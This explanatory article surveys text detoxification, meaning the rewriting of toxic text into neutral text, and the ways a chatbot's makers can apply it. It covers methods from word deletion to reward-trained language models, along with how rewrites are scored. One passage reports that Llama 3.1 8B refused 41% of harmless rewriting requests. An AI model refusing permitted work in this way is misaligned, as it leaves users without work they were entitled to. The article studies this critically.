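# Rewriting toxic text into neutral text for chatbots, compared with filtering it out

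## What does it mean to detoxify a text, and where can a chatbot's makers do it?

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of rude, insulting, hateful or obscene text in neutral words, with as little change as possible to what the text says. Researchers developed it mainly for social networks and comment sections, as an alternative to taking posts down. A chatbot's makers can also use it to rewrite toxic text in the data its language model learns from, in users' messages and in the model's own replies, though they usually delete or block such text instead.

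A post on an imaginary home-repair forum might read, "Only an idiot unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve under the sink." The plumbing advice is sound, but the sentence insults everyone who has done the job in the wrong order. A rewriter, meaning a program or language model that produces neutral versions of toxic text, might turn it into "Always shut off the valve under the sink before you unscrew a tap." This version keeps the advice and, with the word "always", some of its urgency.

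### Which texts are toxic

For years researchers measured toxicity mostly with Perspective API, a free service from the Google company Jigsaw. It is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how toxic a text is. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. Because this definition depends on a comment's likely effect on other people, a list of words can't determine whether a comment is toxic. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. It will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much of the research still uses its definition.

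Other researchers define toxicity by vocabulary. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) call a text toxic if it contains vulgar or profane language, even if it insults nobody, as when a film fan swears out of delight. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of swearing in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*. They annotated 4,308 posts from gaming communities, mostly ones devoted to romance video games. They started from Perspective's wording, but counted a complaint about a product or a story as toxic only if it contained a direct insult, slur, threat or harassment toward a person, group or character. They would therefore treat swearing about a badly designed banner as a harmless complaint. "This damn valve is stuck again" would also be harmless by their definition,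 although El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues would call it toxic.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) went further still in separating toxicity from offensive language. They were preparing old books and newspapers as training data, and they scored each text from 0 to 3 for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence. Their annotators deliberately disregarded slurs and offensive words, to catch prejudice in texts that contained none. A politely worded Victorian essay arguing that a foreign nation is inferior would score high, while the sentence about the tap would probably score 0.

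Definitions of toxicity vary. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on software developers' conversations, quotes one that includes flirtation. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) distinguishes hate speech, which is abuse of specific groups, from toxic speech, which is vulgar or profane but not necessarily abusive. Many datasets combine hate speech, harassment, profanity and incivility, which *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) identifies as one reason results are hard to compare. A figure for "the share of toxic text" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

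What counts as toxic also depends on who applies the definition. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared human and machine labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The human raters, by majority, called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Given the same question and definitions, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 called 27% of a sample toxic. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that the raters had found harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Advice often uses "you", so a developer who sorts forum pages with such a labeler may lose a lot of civil advice. Haiku did not show the same bias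 on dialogues between people and chatbots.

### When a rewrite counts as detoxified

*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) sets three conditions for a detoxified text. Its style must be neutral, it must keep as much of the meaningful content as possible, and it must be at least as fluent as the original. Most of the source texts are hasty social media posts, so the rewrite isn't expected to be better written than they are.

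A rewrite has to meet all the conditions at once, because each is easy to meet alone. Copying out the sentence about the tap preserves its content perfectly, and "Have a pleasant day" is neutral and fluent. Deleting the word "idiot" removes the insult but leaves the ungrammatical "Only an unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve under the sink". Deleting the whole phrase "Only an idiot" leaves "unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve under the sink", which describes the mistake without warning against it. Presumably for reasons like these, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, told the people who wrote their reference rewrites to rephrase wherever they could and to delete words only as a last resort.

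Researchers treat detoxification as a case of text style transfer, the task of changing how a text is said but not what it says. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, defines the task as taking a text x in style S and producing a text x̂ in a different style S′ that preserves whatever content of x does not depend on style. For example, the impolite "Shut up! the video is starting!" becomes "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly." *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) describes the same task as learning the probability p(t′ | s, t), where t is the original text, s the desired style and t′ the new text. Style transfer is harder than just writing in style s because the output must also stay close to t.

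The problem is the phrase "content that does not depend on style". One standard example in the same overview is the change from negative to positive, in which "The food is tasteless" becomes "The food is delicious", a different claim about the food. Researchers tolerate such cases because they often define style by data. In *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), a style is whatever sets one collection of texts apart from texts in general, and a classifier can measure it. This definition is practical, since anyone with a collection of toxic comments and a collection of neutral ones can begin work. But if the toxic collection happens to contain more talk of politics, or more second-person address, these also become part of the "toxic style", and a program may learn to remove them.

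Detoxifying a text means making it neutral rather than friendly or positive, so a harsh judgement should remain harsh. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), the page of a research competition in fifteen languages, gives "What a bad excuse for a reason" as one model answer, in which "bad" replaces a vulgar word. The organisers accept only sentences in which rude or obscene words surround some meaningful neutral content, because some texts have no neutral version.

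Even within these limits, a program has to account for the norms of the community it serves. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Tatar, points out that people unfamiliar with such norms may not notice that a text is toxic.

### Three points in the life of a chatbot

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, much of which comes from the web. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the word that actually came next a little more likely. After training on enough forum pages, the model will assign a substantial probability to "idiot" after "Only an". In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace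 toxic output to pretraining.

The developers then tune the model by adjusting its weights further on a much smaller set of sample conversations and graded answers, until it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. Next they deploy the model by putting it behind a website or an app. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed from then on, and the model generates a reply to each user's message one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

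This gives the makers three places to deal with toxic text: the training data (for both pretraining and tuning), the user's incoming message, and the model's outgoing reply. Not every maker can use all three. Arnett and colleagues observe that developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download cannot place a safeguard between the model and its users. Whoever runs the downloaded model may or may not add one. The training data matter more for these developers because the effects of changing the data remain in the model after it is downloaded.

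### Leave, label, delete, rewrite or discard

The choices are much the same at each point, but their effects differ. In the table, the sentence about the tap appears first as a forum post in the training data, then as text a user pastes into the chat to ask whether it is true, and finally as the chatbot's answer to a plumbing question.

| Choice | In the training data | In the user's message | In the chatbot's reply |
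|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | The model learns the advice and the insult together | The model answers the message as it stands | The user reads the insult |
| Label it | A tag marks the post as insulting | A note alerts the model to the insult | A warning precedes the reply |
| Delete the offending words | The corpus gains a broken sentence | The model has to guess at the missing word | The user sees a gap or asterisks |
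| Rewrite it | The model learns "Always shut off the valve…" | The model receives the neutral version | The user reads the neutral version |
| Discard the whole | The post disappears, perhaps with the entire page | The user gets a refusal and no answer | A stock answer replaces the advice |

Discarding toxic text is called filtering when it removes whole documents from a training corpus because a word list or a classifier flags them. It is called blocking when it withholds a message or a reply, usually with a refusal or a stock answer in its place. Arnett and colleagues recount how the compilers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a well-known collection of web text, dropped every document that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities. Because the rule applied to whole documents, a page with forty polite answers about plumbing would be removed if one other answer contained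 a listed word.

Google has also used labelling, attaching tags based on Perspective's scores to part of the training data for its model PaLM 2. Arnett and colleagues proposed a mixed policy, in which mildly toxic texts stay in the corpus with a content warning and the worst ones are rewritten. For online posts, Edman and colleagues describe rewriting toxic or profane language and answering severe hate with counter-speech, that is, arguing back. The two policies therefore assign rewriting to opposite ends of the toxicity scale. Part of the reason is that a training corpus has no author to argue with. But detoxification researchers define their task as making the tone neutral while leaving the content unchanged, which is hardest with the worst texts. On that count, Edman and colleagues' policy looks like the more natural use of detoxification.

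Most of the thinking about detoxifying users' messages comes from social networks. The organisers of the PAN competition note that these networks usually just block toxic posts, and would rather show the user a neutral version of the message. This protects other readers, but a message to a chatbot often has none, so the case for changing it has to rest on something else, such as its effect on the model's answer.

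In the talk *Filtering and paraphrasing toxic utterances in dialogue systems*, Dale (2021), who helped build the first Russian rewriters, listed cleaning chatbot replies as one use of detoxification. But he judged that filtering was so far more efficient than rewriting for chatbots, and that removing or bleeping out the bad words was the safest method he had tried in Russian. When given a rude question about a book, one of his programs had produced a paraphrase that was still insulting. Rewriters have improved a good deal since, so his conclusion is best read as applying to the tools of 2021.

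### Detoxifying a text and detoxifying a model

In the same literature, "detoxification" can also mean making a model less likely to produce toxic language, which leaves existing texts, such as forum posts, unchanged. Shao and colleagues sort the usual methods into four groups. Developers can train the model further, on clean text or with human feedback. They can adjust its choice of words during generation, for example by lowering the probability of "idiot" each time it comes up. They can add instructions to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Or they can find the components inside the model that are tied to toxic output and edit their weights directly.

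The techniques still overlap. Shao and colleagues list several sentence-rewriting programs among the methods that interfere with word choice, and their own rewriter works by suppressing toxic words as it writes. The difference is that detoxification starts with an original whose meaning should be preserved. Suppose a chatbot drafts the sentence about the tap and a second program turns the draft into neutral advice before the user sees it. That is text detoxification, and one can compare the two versions to check whether the advice is still the same. If the chatbot is instead prevented from producing the word "idiot" in the first place, there is no earlier draft to compare, so the question of content preservation does not arise.

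Rewriting the training data counts as text detoxification by this test because each document has an original and a rewritten version, although the purpose is a better model. Shao and colleagues favour this method because they think the others suppress toxic output without preventing the model from learning toxic material.

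## How does a program turn a toxic sentence into a neutral one?

A rewriter has to find what makes a forum post, a user's message or a chatbot's draft reply toxic and replace it with something neutral. Until about 2022, designers built most rewriters without examples of toxic sentences paired with good rewrites, because hardly any existed. They had large collections of toxic comments and of neutral ones, and looked for ways to turn the first kind into the second. Then researchers paid people to write thousands of pairs, and models trained on these replaced the earlier programs. Since about 2024, the usual rewriter has been a large language model that users either prompt or train further on the same kind of pairs.

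The older programs are obsolete, but recent systems reuse their parts and make some of the same mistakes. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) ran several of the older programs on the sentence "your types of examples are idiotic". The sentence is mildly rude, and a good rewrite should keep its claim that the examples are bad.

### Deleting and replacing words

The simplest rewriter compares each word with a list of obscenities and insults and removes the matches. It turns the example sentence into "your types of examples are", which is neutral but unfinished. Deletion works well when the listed word only adds force, such as a swear word before "problem" when someone asks what exactly your problem is, but it fails when the word is part of the sentence's meaning. For example, it turned a crude statement that a man had done nothing for Palestine into "he hasn t done for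 palestine". Deletion also misses toxic wording that isn't on the list, so it left "to suggest otherwise is stupidly inflammatory" unchanged.

CondBERT replaces toxic words instead of just removing them. It is named after BERT, a Google language model trained to predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* presented an early Russian version. The version's main appeal was that it didn't need a parallel corpus, which is a collection of toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) presented the English version that later researchers used for comparison.

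CondBERT first finds the toxic words using a simple classifier, which has learned a weight for every word from toxic and neutral comments. It replaces each toxic word with a blank, or mask, and BERT predicts words that could fill the blank, with a probability for each. CondBERT then reranks these candidates, raising those close in meaning to the original word and lowering those that are toxic, and inserts the best. It can fill one blank with several words.

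CondBERT turned the example sentence into "your types of examples are very interesting". The result is neutral and fluent, but it turns a complaint into a compliment. Praise and criticism both fit the blank after "your types of examples are", so BERT's probabilities give little guidance on which to choose. The check on closeness in meaning doesn't reliably help either, because programs of this kind estimate a word's meaning largely from the words around it, and words with opposite meanings often appear in the same places. Having to fill the blank causes other errors too. For example, CondBERT changed a vulgar remark that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq were still in a terrible state into a remark that they "still exist today".

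### Steering a paraphraser

ParaGeDi, the other method in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, writes the whole sentence anew. It combines two models. One is a paraphraser, which restates a sentence in other words without regard to its tone. The other is a language model that has learned from toxic and neutral texts, each with a label, and can therefore estimate how well a piece of text fits either style. At every step the program multiplies their estimates:

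P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, c) ∝ P_para(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) · P_style(c | y₁…yₜ)ʷ

x is the original sentence, y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the words written so far, yₜ is a candidate for the next word and c is the desired style, here neutral. P_para is the paraphraser's probability for the candidate. P_style is the probability that the text is neutral if it continues with that candidate, and the exponent w sets how strongly style counts. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the products to add up to 1.

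P_style comes from Bayes' rule. The style model calculates how probable the words y₁…yₜ would be in a neutral text and in a toxic one. With equal prior odds, the probability of "neutral" is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after "Your types of examples are" the paraphraser gives "stupid" a probability of 0.40 and "weird" 0.10, and the style model gives the sentence a 0.05 probability of being neutral with "stupid" and 0.90 with "weird". With w = 1, the products are 0.02 for "stupid" and 0.09 for "weird", so "weird" is now four and a half times as probable. ParaGeDi's actual output was "Your types of examples are weird." This is closer to the original than "very interesting", although "weird" does not necessarily mean bad.

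Because ParaGeDi generates the whole sentence from scratch, it can also lose parts that were never toxic. It turned the remark about Venezuela and Iraq into a claim that their economies were "still intact", and an angry refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say". *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) also found, across several datasets, that ParaGeDi's output was the most natural of the methods compared but differed most from the original, while CondBERT's was the least natural.

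### Masking by comparing two models

CondBERT's classifier gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, so it cannot recognise an insult made of ordinary words. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* by looking at each word in context. They took BART, a language model that had learned to restore damaged text, and trained two additional versions of it, one, the expert, on a million non-toxic comments from news sites and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

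MaRCo hides each word of the sentence in turn. Both versions then give a probability to every word that could fill the gap, which yields two distributions, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert. The program measures how far apart they are:

dᵢ = ½ · KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ · KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions over words, KL(A ‖ B), is the sum over all words of A(word) · log(A(word) / B(word)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. MaRCo divides each word's distance by the average for the sentence and masks every word that scores above 1.2.

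The sentence "your types of examples are idiotic" can illustrate how MaRCo chooses which words to mask, although Hallinan and colleagues did not publish a rewrite of it. With "types" hidden, the expert and the anti-expert would probably predict much the same words. With "idiotic" hidden, the anti-expert should give insults a much higher probability than the expert does, so MaRCo would mask that word. Because the threshold is purely relative, even a polite sentence will usually have some words above it, so the next stage has to be able to put a masked word back.

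To write the new sentence, MaRCo combines the scores of three models for each next word:

P(next word) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

The scores z come from the unaltered BART, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The unaltered BART receives the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the other two receive the masked version. Where the expert and anti-expert give similar scores, this copying tendency restores the original word. Where the anti-expert strongly favours a word that the expert does not, the subtraction lowers the word's total enough to exclude it. Hallinan and colleagues set α₂ to roughly three times α₁, so avoiding toxic words counted for more than imitating neutral comments. However, the formula does not favour polite criticism over a compliment, so "idiotic" could still become "interesting".

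Researchers tested MaRCo, a program that rewrites toxic text, on biased remarks that people had reported on a blog or in a Reddit community, and on hate speech that annotators had written to fool a classifier. In pairwise comparisons, human raters judged MaRCo's version less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. MaRCo identified "cotton" as the offensive word in a racist allusion to slavery, but the other two programs left it in. ParaGeDi also replaced an ableist slur with "monk", so in its version the speaker refused to eat food a monk had touched.

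But the raters judged toxicity and grammar, not meaning. When someone complained about living in a place because "There's so many black people around", MaRCo dropped "black", which turned the sentence into a complaint about crowds. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a sentence's toxic meaning from the rest. More recently, Shao, Wang and colleagues have used a related way of contrasting models, called soft contrastive decoding, to rewrite training corpora.

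### Learning from human rewrites

None of these programs learned from examples of good rewrites, so Logacheva and colleagues set out to supply some. They took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of Reddit, Twitter and a collection of online comments released by Jigsaw. They chose sentences of 5 to 20 words or word pieces that a classifier rated as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. Workers on a crowdsourcing platform then carried out three tasks.

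1. Three workers received each sentence and rewrote it so that it no longer sounded offensive but meant the same. They could also answer that they couldn't rewrite it, and say why.
2. Workers compared each rewrite with its original and said whether the two meant the same.
3. Workers looked at the rewrite alone and said whether it contained offence or swear words.

Three to five people made each check. A rewrite entered the corpus, and its writer got paid, only if it passed both checks with high confidence. Workers who declined to rewrite a sentence got paid if at least one other worker had declined it too. These rules made it unprofitable to submit nonsense or skip everything.

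The resulting corpus, also called ParaDetox, contains 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost $811.55. On average, the workers made 1.36 edits per sentence and shortened it from 12.1 words to 10.4. Such light editing is unsurprising, since they earned two cents for a page of five sentences. Among the Reddit sentences, 28% of the edits removed or replaced a common swear word, compared with only 3% among the Jigsaw comments. The Jigsaw comments were also the hardest to rewrite, since only 3,054 of the 7,000 ended up in the corpus, compared with 4,947 sentences from Reddit.

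Logacheva and colleagues used the pairs to train BART, the same model that MaRCo builds on. Without this training, BART nearly always copied the toxic sentence. During training, it receives the toxic sentence and estimates the probability of each word in the human rewrite, and the procedure adjusts its weights to raise those probabilities. The pairs don't label which words are toxic or what kind of edit to make. From many pairs, BART learns to delete some swear words, replace an insult for a person with "person", and replace a vulgar expression for caring about something with "cares". For the example sentence, the trained model produced "Your types of examples are not good." Of the four published outputs, only this one is a complete sentence that still means the examples are bad.

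Six language technology researchers then rated the programs' outputs for 200 test sentences. The last column gives the share of outputs that met all three criteria.

| Program | Neutral | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | 93.5% | 25% | 61.5% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 93% | 41.5% | 87% | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 83% | 92.5% | 96% | 76% |

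CondBERT did worse overall than plain deletion because it so often changed the meaning. BART did best, partly because the test sentences came from the same sources and selection process as its training pairs. Still, it produced twice as many good rewrites as the next best program, a large margin that explains why researchers turned to collecting pairs.

Logacheva and colleagues also found that training a rewriter might not take many pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In automatic scoring, a BART model trained on 1,000 pairs came close to one trained on the whole corpus, although they warn that automatic scores can mislead. Researchers in the earlier Russian study had guessed that several hundred pairs would be enough. The quality of the pairs seems to matter more than the quantity. Logacheva and colleagues also searched an existing collection of paraphrases for toxic and neutral versions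 of the same sentence. A model trained on 1,393 of these pairs that workers had checked was a better rewriter than one trained on 500,000 that a program had selected.

A model trained this way can also learn the workers' bad habits. Some workers replaced "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, as if any unpleasant subject were offensive, and many corrected spelling and slang that wasn't toxic. The model may also miss toxic wording that the pairs don't contain. *DetoxLLM* (2024) reports that one such model corrected "dont" but left "crap" unchanged when it was disguised with an extra symbol.

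### More languages, and pairs written by machines

ParaDetox is in English. The cheapest way to train a rewriter for another language would be to translate it, and Dementieva and colleagues tried this for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish in MultiParaDetox. Rewriters trained on the translated pairs left too much toxicity in place. In Russian, a classifier rated 45% of their outputs neutral, compared with 77% when the same model was trained on pairs written in Russian. Each language has its own insults, and many have no English equivalent, so they never appear in text translated from English.

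MultiParaDetox instead repeats the ParaDetox procedure in each new language. The organisers start from a collection of toxic texts or, if there is none, search ordinary posts for words on a list of toxic terms. They drop sentences in which at least half the words are toxic, since little would remain to rewrite. Then they translate the instructions for the three tasks, have native speakers correct them, and recruit workers who pass a language test. This yielded rewrites for 8,500 Russian sentences, 2,122 Ukrainian ones and only 337 Spanish ones. The Spanish source sentences came partly from a hate speech collection, and workers found more than half of them impossible to rewrite.

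Crowdsourcing platforms do not have enough speakers of some languages. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) therefore relied on a few native speakers, either hired assistants or colleagues, for German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. The German speakers could rewrite only 1,103 of 3,521 candidate sentences. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* used two annotators and a moderator for Tatar. For each pair of toxic and neutral sentences, they recorded whether they had deleted a word or reformulated the sentence, which most earlier corpora do not show. Some social media users type Tatar with Russian letters. For their posts, the team wrote one neutral version in the same spelling and another in the full Tatar alphabet, so that a program would not treat the spelling as part of the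 toxicity.

*LLM in the Loop* (2025) replaced the crowd workers in all three ParaDetox tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which produced 8,276 pairs for hate speech. This is fast and spares people from reading the material. But the meaning and toxicity checks were meant to catch the writer's mistakes, and a model that checks its own work may well repeat them. Hate speech is also the material that human workers most often judge impossible to rewrite faithfully.

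Translation has come back into limited use as a supplement. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, needed pairs for six languages that had none, including Japanese and Hebrew. They translated 3,600 human-written pairs into each, used their own rewriter to produce more from unpaired toxic sentences, and discarded pairs in which the two sentences were almost identical or differed too much in meaning. About 18,000 pairs in fifteen languages remained. Before training on these pairs, their model had already learned from text in many languages, which may be why translated examples worked better for it than for the smaller model in MultiParaDetox.

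### Prompts, tags and second passes

A large language model can rewrite a toxic sentence when asked. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions alone and with instructions plus a few sample rewrites. With well-chosen samples, the model outperformed the best earlier systems on ParaDetox without further training. Smaller models did less well. In the MultiParaDetox experiments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA wrote text that was almost always neutral but often had little to do with the original and was sometimes in the wrong language.

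Prompts have since become more elaborate. Dang and D'Elia instruct the model to identify the toxic elements, work out what the sentence says, rewrite it in neutral words, and check the result. These instructions borrow from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Before each sentence, Dang and D'Elia also place the three most similar toxic sentences from their collection, with their rewrites. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues had earlier used chain-of-thought prompting differently. They had GPT-4 describe the tone, toxicity and language of 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages, grouped the descriptions, and used the groups to tailor the prompt to the kind of toxicity in each sentence.

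Word lists now have a smaller role in these systems. The program marks a listed word instead of deleting it, and the language model determines what to do with it. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) tagged each listed word and instructed the model to pay special attention to the tagged words. In the example sentence, the tags would go around "idiotic", and the model could replace it with "not good" based on the rest of the sentence. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) also built toxicity lexicons into their prompts.

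The tags can only be as good as the list, and the list that Lai-Lopez and colleagues used has 140,517 entries for Russian but 247 for German and 133 for Hindi. They suggest that tagging helped particularly with subtle toxicity. This is hard to believe, because tagging from a list cannot catch an insult made of ordinary words.

In Lai-Lopez and colleagues' system, a small toxicity classifier scores each rewrite and sends it back for another pass if the probability that it is toxic is above 0.5. This catches some insults that survive the first attempt. But the classifier doesn't check whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning, so "Your types of examples are very interesting" would pass, while a faithful but harsh rewrite might be sent back and come out weaker. A classifier that overreacts to particular words, as Claude Haiku did to "you" in Yue and Vance's comparison, would also send back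 many sentences that were already fine. Lai-Lopez and colleagues report that their system lost some similarity to the original in exchange for lower toxicity.

The strongest systems train the language model as well as prompting it. Dang and D'Elia started with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained small added matrices with about 0.55% as many weights. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, kept training to about three hours, and their system ranked first in several languages at the PAN 2025 competition. However, they generated three rewrites of each sentence and chose the one that scored best against a human-written reference. A chatbot has no reference for a new message, so it would have to choose another way, and the results could be worse.

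Prompted models also sometimes refuse the task. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, gave the 671 ParaDetox test sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It refused 278 of them (41%) when given instructions alone, and 213 when the prompt included five sample rewrites. Crowd workers had already rewritten these sentences successfully. Yu and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which they say makes chat models very sensitive to toxic material, even when the request is to make it harmless. They report no refusals from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, so the rate evidently depends on the model.

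When a model refuses to rewrite a toxic sentence, whoever runs the rewriter still has to decide what to do with that sentence. Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a failed detoxification but had to leave refusals out of the averages for similarity and fluency, so a model that often refuses can look better on those two measures than it is.

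### Learning from a reward

Training on pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites teaches a model to reproduce those rewrites, even though most sentences have several good ones. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own versions, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches and got their best results with only 20% of the annotated ParaDetox training data.

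They first drew that 20% at random, a little over 2,000 pairs, and discarded those in which the rewrite had drifted too far from the original in meaning. They trained the model on the rest in the ordinary way. For the second stage they used all the toxic sentences in the training set but none of the human rewrites. The model produced four candidates for each sentence, and each candidate received a reward:

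R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

In this formula, s is the toxic sentence and o is the candidate. NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that o is not toxic. Sim measures how similar s and o are in meaning, by comparing lists of numbers that another model computes for each. The constant λ sets how much detoxification counts relative to similarity.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each candidate only with the others for the same sentence. It subtracts the group's average reward from the candidate's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the candidate's advantage. Training then raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. To prevent the model from producing gibberish that scores well, GRPO caps the size of each change and penalizes moving far from the first-stage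 model.

The table works this through for the example sentence, with invented scores and λ = 1.

| Candidate | NonToxic | Sim | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your types of examples are idiotic | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.99 |
| Have a pleasant day | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.04 | −1.01 |
| Your types of examples are not good | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | +1.03 |
| Your types of examples are very interesting | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.73 | +0.97 |

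The reward works well against copying the sentence or writing something pleasant but irrelevant. It works much less well against CondBERT's mistake of turning a criticism into a compliment. Similarity measures like Sim often give a high score to two sentences that differ by a single word, even if that word reverses the meaning. If Sim scores the compliment nearly the same as the criticism, training will encourage both.

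Yu and colleagues used a joint score out of 100 that combines neutrality, similarity and fluency. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.6 after both stages, compared with 65.4 after ordinary training on all the pairs. With the second stage alone and no human rewrites, it scored only 52.7, so the pairs are still necessary. Leaving out the filter for meaning lowered the score by two points.

The two-stage method helped more on unfamiliar text. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on ParaDetox, but by 11.4 and 5.8 points on two other collections. Training on pairs alone may lead a model to memorise the style of one corpus, which would explain the difference. Both models still had trouble with implied toxicity and with posts full of web addresses, usernames and emojis.

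Llama's score changed by only a point or two when it was trained on a share of the pairs other than 20%. It scored 68.5 with 10% and about 67.3 with 30% or 40%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more pairs produces four candidates of much the same quality, so their advantages are close to zero and the model has little left to learn from. Using only 20% of the pairs may also save less human work than it appears to. Yu and colleagues trained the reward's toxicity classifier on "the training set". If that included the neutral halves of the ParaDetox pairs, the rewrites left out of the first stage still contributed to the second.

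The trained Llama also scored higher than the human rewrites, which got 65.4. But the joint score, like the reward, depends largely on a toxicity classifier and a measure of similarity, so the model, unlike the crowd workers, had been trained on something very close to the test.

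## How are rewrites scored, and how good are they?

How much it means that Yu and colleagues' model outscored human rewrites depends on how the score works and whether people agree with it.

Researchers usually score a rewrite from 0 to 1 for non-toxicity, for similarity to the original and for fluency. In the multilingual competitions that now set the standard, the organisers multiply the three scores for each sentence and average the products over all n test sentences. The result is the joint score:

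J = (1/n) · Σᵢ (non-toxicityᵢ · similarityᵢ · fluencyᵢ)

### What each score measures

In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) describe how they computed each part for the first of these competitions. They measured non-toxicity as a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is neutral. They built the classifier by training XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language.

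For similarity they used LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If u is the vector of the toxic sentence and v that of the rewrite, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Fluency was scored with ChrF, which compares the rewrite with one written by a person, called the reference. P is the share of the rewrite's short character sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the rewrite. The score is 2PR / (P + R). ChrF measures similarity to one person's wording, so even a perfectly fluent rewrite gets a low score if it uses different words.

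The table applies the joint score to "Only an idiot unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve under the sink", with invented numbers.

| Output | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged copy | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| "Only an unscrews a tap before…" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| "Have a pleasant day" | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
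| "Always shut off the valve…" | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

An average would give each of the three bad outputs about 0.7, because two high scores offset a low one. Multiplying the scores instead gives a low result whenever one of them is near zero.

The organisers also have to multiply the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences. Suppose a program copies half of its sentences unchanged and answers the other half with "Have a pleasant day". None of its outputs is a usable rewrite, yet its averages are 0.52 for non-toxicity, 0.55 for similarity and 0.97 for fluency, which multiply to 0.28. Multiplying sentence by sentence gives 0.05 for each copy and 0.10 for each pleasantry, so the average joint score is only 0.07.

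### The 2024 competition

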